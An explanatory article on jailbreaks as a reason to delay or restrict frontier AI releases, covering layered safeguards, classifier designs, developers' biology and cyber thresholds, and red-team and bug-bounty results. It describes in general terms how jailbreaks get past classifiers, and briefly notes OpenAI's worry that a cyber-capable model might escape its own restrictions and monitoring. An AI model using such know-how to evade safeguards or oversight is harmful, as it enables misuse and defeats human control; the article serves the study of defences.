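# Jailbreak risk as a reason to restrict the release of frontier AI models: cyber and biological misuse

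## What a jailbreak is and why it can stop a release

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test new frontier models for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. If a model has such abilities, its developer may hold it back, limit who can use it, or withdraw it after launch, because anyone with a working jailbreak could get that help.

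Safeguards are everything that stops misuse of a released model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, defines them more narrowly in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. One example is a model declining to write ransomware. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests and answers during a conversation and blocks those that look dangerous, so the main model may never reply to the ransomware request. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break safeguards to find their weaknesses. Government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

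Uplift is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have given an attacker a lot of uplift if it had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, but it would give none by finding it today, because every security scanner already detects it. Abilities are dual use when they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a company looking for flaws in its own code and an attacker looking for flaws in someone else's need the same work from the model.

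A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most or all of a class of blocked requests, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else.

### The layers between a user and a dangerous answer

Developers stack several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth, because they expect each to fail some of the time. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the strategy as combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that the 2026 edition compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a dangerous request gets through only if the holes line up.

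Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests, but it can fail on requests unlike those in the training. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. Greater general ability does not seem to fix this by itself. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they held up in a public attack competition, and found that the more capable models were only a little more robust. He attributes the big improvements to deliberate spending on classifiers and extra training.

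Classifiers catch some of the dangerous content that refusal training misses, but they also miss some, and users can evade them. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin, which means the classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This hinders legitimate users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to stop one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging work. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's classifier so that it would block far fewer benign biology questions.

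Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across a user's activity. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to make this possible, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it rates as higher risk. Much of this monitoring happens after the model has answered, so the developer has time to notice and close the account of an intruder who needs hundreds of exchanges to work through a company's network, but is too late to stop someone who needs a single good answer.

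Access limits determine who can use the model or its riskier functions. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic reserves it for vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, as The Hacker News (2026) reported at launch. Such limits depend on how well the developer knows its users. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time and had to cut off access for everyone. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer loses control of all the layers. Davies notes that attackers who hold the parameters can remove any guardrail.

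An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get past these defences. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's protection against biological misuse. In November 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the figure at 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − 0.062)^10, or about 47%. Real attempts are not independent, and breaking a safeguard in a test is far from producing a usable weapon, so this calculation is only an illustration. Monitoring adds to the other layers because failed attempts leave a record, which the developer may be able to act on before one succeeds.

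### From dangerous ability to a condition of release

OpenAI applied this reasoning when it released Astra in September 2026. It started with what the model could do when its safeguards were relaxed. Its published benchmark results came from a version for vetted defenders that allowed more cyber functions than the public default. In separate tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer.

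OpenAI then compared this ability with a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical, which roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It still released the model because it judged that the safeguards made the risk of severe harm low enough.

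Permission to release therefore depended on the safeguards. A jailbreak bypasses some or all of them, giving the user something closer to the model OpenAI tested than to the one it meant to sell, so a developer that relies on safeguards must show that they resist jailbreaks. If it cannot, it no longer has grounds for releasing the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* similarly describes misuse safeguards as becoming crucial to safe deployment as systems grow more capable.

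No frontier model would meet a condition that no jailbreak exists. By the time of Davies's talk, his team had broken every model it had tested, though the effort required had grown. One model fell in about 10 minutes to an attack already in public circulation, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Anthropic suspects that no developer can achieve perfect resistance for now, and argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company was defending its own product, but AISI's record supports its view that perfect resistance is currently out of reach. Developers can promise only a degree of resistance. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and to detect quickly those that succeed.

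This reasoning can fail at several points, and the dispute over a particular release is usually about one of them. One is that the measured ability may be overstated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination). It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. Such checks are harder to do in biology, where a good written answer also has to work in a laboratory. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised by Inside Privacy, found substantial uncertainty about how much AI models add to real-world biological risk, given the practical barriers to making biological weapons.

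Other tools may offer the same help as a jailbroken model. Anthropic found in testing that several less capable models could also identify the flaws at the centre of the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked four leading models under identical conditions. They broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker blocked by one developer's safeguards can therefore use another developer's model. However, this excuses a weak safeguard only if the other model is equally capable, which the developer of the most capable model can seldom claim.

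Monitoring may also catch the misuse in time to prevent harm, even after a jailbreak succeeds. It works better against cyber operations that run for days through one account than against a user who can take an answer away and work offline.

### Why biology and cyber carry the argument

AISI gives priority to chemical, biological and cyber misuse because the harm could be particularly large. An epidemic could kill people who had no connection to the attacker, and an attack on a power grid or banking system could affect millions of users at once. However, a jailbreak changes the danger only if knowledge is what would-be attackers lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the misuse of AI by individuals in a January 2026 essay. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he feared a world in which everyone has a "superintelligent genius in their pocket" and was particularly worried about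 biological weapons.

The argument for restricting release applies differently to cyber and biological misuse. A cyber attacker who has a computer and an internet connection lacks mostly expertise. A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model can help with those only indirectly. But biological harm is harder to repair. Defenders can patch a software flaw and restore many damaged systems from backups, though they can't undo data theft or deaths during a hospital outage, and they have no equivalent fix for a pathogen that has begun to spread. The case for restriction therefore rests on the number of people who could act with expert help in cyber, and on a vast and permanent worst case in biology.

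Some jailbreaks only get a model to tell an offensive joke. Anyone can write such a joke without help, and the harm is mostly limited to the people who read it. Davies distinguishes one-off toxic remarks like this from the jailbreaks his team looks for, which repeatedly yield accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a dangerous project requires. Developers have put more effort into preventing the more dangerous kind. On one model, his team needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Some jailbreaks do not count as a cyber risk. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop users from extracting its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and publishes them itself.

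Fraud is a harder case. It harms many people, and AI models can assist with it. But there were already many well-equipped fraudsters before these models existed, and banks and courts can sometimes reverse the losses. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

### The forms a restriction can take

Restrictions shut out legitimate users along with attackers. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* raises this problem for cyber in particular, where measures against attackers can also slow the development of tools that find flaws before attackers do. Developers have therefore used several forms short of keeping a model from everyone, often in combination:

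- Delay. OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.
- Staged release, in which access widens as evidence comes in. A small group of testers received Astra's advanced cyber functions first, with a larger circle of defenders to follow.
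- Trusted access, which gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's example, and OpenAI runs a similar programme under the name Daybreak.
- Blocked features. The public version of Astra launched with secure code review available and exploit creation switched off, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes. Fable 5 passes flagged cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.
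- Withdrawal of a model already on sale. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, to comply with the US government's order, and restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

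## The written thresholds for biology and cyber, 2023 to 2026

Developers choose among these restrictions under frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with their own. Each framework sets capability thresholds for a few dangerous abilities and lists the safeguards that go with them. The companies have since rewritten their frameworks several times. Their biology thresholds are now similar, but OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber and Anthropic has none.

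### How the frameworks developed

Anthropic's first version sorted models and their protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for models of that time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. In October 2024 the company narrowed the term to mean groups of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds to trigger them. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, arguing that these could miss new risks or be too cautious. Instead, its staff had to make the case that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

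Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of these revisions, where it admits that it did not fully follow the first version's rules. It finished one round of testing three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

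Anthropic completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, saying whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023. OpenAI recalled in August 2026 that models in late 2023 were well short of the abilities that now concern it. The first version had four levels of risk, from low to critical. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only High and Critical, because the lower two had played no part in the company's decisions. A High model would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while a Critical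 one would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI also changed how it tests safeguards. It used to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities on the model with safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but the score reveals little about what someone with a jailbreak could get from the model. OpenAI now measures ability on a version that almost never refuses, then assesses each safeguard separately. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models become more capable.

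Another revision is under way, which OpenAI promised on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described it as a rewrite of the company's main security document. By November OpenAI had changed some of its practice. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI was still using its existing ratings that month, when it rated a specialised model Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

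Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which concerns misuse by people with low to medium resources, and another for help with high-impact cyber attacks. The company must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, before it generally releases a model that reaches either level.

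Meta based the thresholds in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 on outcomes. It described specific cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes and graded models by how much they would contribute to one. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled the catastrophe, unless it could reduce the risk. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed OpenAI's criteria for which abilities to track.

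### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic abbreviates its two chemical and biological thresholds as CB-1, for known kinds of weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cyber. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | Feared user | What the model must enable | What crossing it requires |
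|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, red-teaming and rewards for reported jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
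| OpenAI, biological High | Novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Safeguards of a High standard before outside release |
| OpenAI, biological Critical | An expert, or no human operator at all | "A highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
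| OpenAI, cyber High | No specific user | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | High-standard safeguards before outside release, and others before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | "Unilateral actors", who need only state a goal | "Functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |

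CB-1 and biological High describe nearly the same person, someone with basic scientific training who could not make a known weapon alone. OpenAI measures that person's uplift against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses a fixed date only for CB-2, where it compares models with the best AI models of 2023. The date can determine whether a model meets the threshold, because a model that adds little to today's tools may add a great deal to those of 2021.

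OpenAI's upper threshold concerns an expert who gains the ability to develop something new. Anthropic's concerns a funded team that lacks one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and a model meets it only if it can fill that gap from design through dissemination. The kind of user Anthropic fears has changed. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but none of the six thresholds in the table mentions a state.

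The companies differ more in the last column. OpenAI promises to stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet a higher standard for CB-2 than for CB-1, but Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength, which it first activated in May 2025, to more uses. It could therefore sell a model that crosses CB-2 without meeting the standard it recommends, and still comply with its policy.

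### What red-teaming must show, and who decides

Anthropic recommends that the developer of a CB-1 model make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Under this wording, a jailbreak that works only once, or that the developer fixes within days, does not invalidate the case. Under the stricter CB-2 standard, "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". Anthropic expects to keep meeting the CB-1 standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

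Anthropic explained its concern with universal jailbreaks in May 2025, when it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It thought the main biological danger at that level was that many people would get a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a more measurable goal. It aimed to build a method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would at least match the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, several hundred outsiders who can earn rewards for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with the biological bounties it had run between April and September. The result, which Anthropic assessed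 itself, concerns its skill at finding weaknesses and does not establish how long a well-funded attacker would need to get past the classifiers.

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a malicious user will not cause severe harm. It may show that the model and its safeguards resist jailbreaks, that monitoring will stop misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. At least one of these must cover every plausible known route to the harm. OpenAI could therefore release a model that can be jailbroken if it can show that monitoring would catch the user in time.

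The evidence suggested in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes the resources red-teamers needed to succeed, the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases, and the time taken to fix a new one. OpenAI sets no pass mark for any of them. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the general directions sensible but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is fair, because two people could agree that a jailbreak took an expert 20 hours and still disagree about whether the framework permits release.

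Management makes that judgement at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

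Outsiders have questioned this arrangement. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, argued that companies that had warned for over a year that safeguards were needed, and then failed to apply them, could not police themselves. Anthropic does commission a third-party review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed the policy's procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were right. Outside experts must examine a Risk Report only in certain cases, such as when the Trust asks for it.

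### Why OpenAI has cyber thresholds and Anthropic does not

OpenAI tracks an ability if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible route to severe harm, the ability can be measured, the harm would be large enough in scale, the outcome is impossible with older tools, and its effects would be immediate or beyond repair. Cyber attacks can meet the scale condition through economic damage alone.

OpenAI gives two reasons for concern at the High level. Automation could increase the number of attacks until defenders can no longer keep up. A model skilled at breaking into systems might also escape OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring, which would make any other danger from the model harder to detect. OpenAI therefore requires extra safeguards for large-scale use of a High cyber model even when the only users are its employees.

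Anthropic does not explain why it has no cyber threshold, but the reason may be its definition of catastrophic risk. The policy covers the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most cyber attacks, even costly ones, fall well short of that, but an engineered pandemic might not. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through its usage policy and other measures. Fable 5 has cyber classifiers, but without a written threshold, outsiders have no published level of cyber ability they can use to check when Anthropic should apply them.

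OpenAI's thresholds are not easy to check either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, since a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it could work without them. Yet it considered biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because small incidents would probably come to light first and the developer could then withdraw the model. That safeguard could fail in biology, where the first incident could be catastrophic.

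### What the companies weakened

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It would then know what the next level of risk looked like before releasing a model that posed the current one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for abandoning the promise with little public notice. Anthropic's main version history did not flag the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it.

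Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it followed a defined process for changes, including board approval. It said it made the change because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also noted that its policy still contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that these were missing. Anthropic's reason explains dropping fixed levels better than it explains dropping the tests, which could have been attached to individual thresholds.

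Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In a bigger change in February 2026, Version 3 replaced this commitment with recommendations for the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

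Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its leading competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to what the policy calls highly capable models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 triggers neither promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

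A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company gave an early warning of such changes in February 2024, telling Obsolete's reporter that voluntary commitments work only until competition intensifies. Criticism of Anthropic's pace continued after the rewrite. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, relayed a Financial Times report in November that the company had activated part of its policy. It added that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

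OpenAI had made its own allowance for competitors in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that a competitor's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

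Anthropic has a comparable procedure for its Risk Reports. If it justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and get explicit approval from both the board and the Trust. Nick Mo, who runs the security firm Ridge Security Technology, gave the underlying argument to Infosecurity Magazine, saying that criminals already use open-weight models with their safeguards removed, so limits on legitimate customers make security harder. But such a clause lets the least careful capable developer influence how much protection the others provide. OpenAI limits the decline by requiring its safeguards to stay "stronger than" that developer's, but they may still be weak if that developer's are very weak.

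OpenAI also missed its own deadline, which it had stated as an expectation, not a promise. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and eleven days later it had still not made the planned update.

### What the law adds

Companies can change a voluntary framework whenever they choose, but governments have begun to attach legal duties to such documents. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026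 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines, and it can require a developer to restrict or recall a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both sets of rules. It repeats the core of the High and Critical definitions under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3, but applies to much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also handles the California definitions in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law. Its chief executive wants legislation to go further, and set out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026.

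## 2025: biology becomes the first ground for requiring jailbreak resistance

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release, might help someone make a biological weapon if it went out without the right safeguards. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, the company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and the staff who test its models for dangerous abilities were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They started work in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and offered to finish within 72 hours by going without sleep. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer.

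After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a short delay, which Amodei still called "painful". If they had concluded otherwise, the company's policy would have required ASL-3 protections. Until those were ready, Anthropic would have had to take an interim measure such as weakening the model, blocking some of its answers or holding it back.

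The model had still improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company expected a later model to reach the threshold soon, so it decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown they were needed.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

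Anthropic already had a prototype of the main protection. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described a way to train classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for which content to allow and which to block. In one of Anthropic's examples, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

An AI model without refusal training writes many requests that fall under the rules, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they also have a model invent new attacks. They add harmless requests from contractors and train the classifiers on all of this data. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real cases of misuse. The rules about permitted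 content are essential because without them the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

Two classifiers then guard the model. The input classifier checks the whole request. The output classifier estimates, at each word or part of a word the model produces, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore see the answer as the model produces it, instead of waiting for a check on the finished text.

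Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they were worried about misuse by novices. A novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs help at most steps of a long process, with precise instructions for each. A jailbreak is useful to a novice only if it works reliably on the vast majority of questions in the field and produces detailed answers.

### How outsiders tested them

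Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty with HackerOne, which organises such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of them actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and told them how the system was built. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An AI model marked the answers against checklists.

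None of the 113 reports met that standard. Nine answered more than six questions at half detail, but at full detail no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached only six across all their reports combined. The researchers' central estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours, though Anthropic usually gives the low end of their estimate, more than 3,000 hours.

One report did seem to answer everything. The researchers traced it to an output classifier they had connected incorrectly, so that a little more text got through after the classifier had flagged an answer. A good classifier can therefore fail if it is badly connected to the rest of the product, a problem OpenAI also had later that year.

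The bounty also showed that refusal training achieved little by itself. On a random sample of the participants' requests, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

To connect these results with real harm, Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps. They assumed the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate of their most successful participant, and would otherwise get only partial information. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but the bounty questions varied in difficulty. At half detail, only four reports answered the most resistant question,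 while more than 30 answered the easiest.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built classifiers from a smaller model with many more rules about permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test of this version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Claude blocked 14% of them without the classifiers and over 95% with them. In 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, though the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

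From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, since it needed changes from question to question, and paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

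Although two conditions made the public challenge easier than a real attack, it did show that a universal jailbreak existed. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them and investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

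### What the 2026 system changed

Anthropic has since replaced the 2025 design. Testers had found jailbreaks in which neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous to a classifier on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange" classifier that checks the answer together with the request. It was more robust than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, the final system first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple calculation that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1%.

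The table compares the versions that red-teamers attacked. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
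| Rebuilt 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

By the testers' own estimates, the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours. That is a good record, but it rests on the fewest attempts in the table, and one success in 198,000 is hard to distinguish statistically from two in 226,000. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts working outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version. When a bounty finds no jailbreaks, the result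 may therefore depend as much on who took part as on how robust the system is.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate for ordinary users fell 87%, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. The improvement is smaller, about a third, when measured against the rebuilt version of the older design, whose rate was already only 0.073%.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a difficult science test in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse help than the developer measured in its tests of dangerous ability. But the loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce the model's capability less.

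### ASL-3 as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, which centred on Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but said it could not yet show that the model was far enough below the threshold to go without these protections.

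The model did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved less and stayed under ASL-2. Obsolete reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible.

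Anthropic's policy therefore required jailbreak resistance even when the company was unsure whether a model had reached the capability threshold. Anthropic found that this took longer to determine the closer a model came to the threshold, which would have made it hard to wait for proof. The company also wanted practice with the protections before it was certain to need them, and it could remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't require them.

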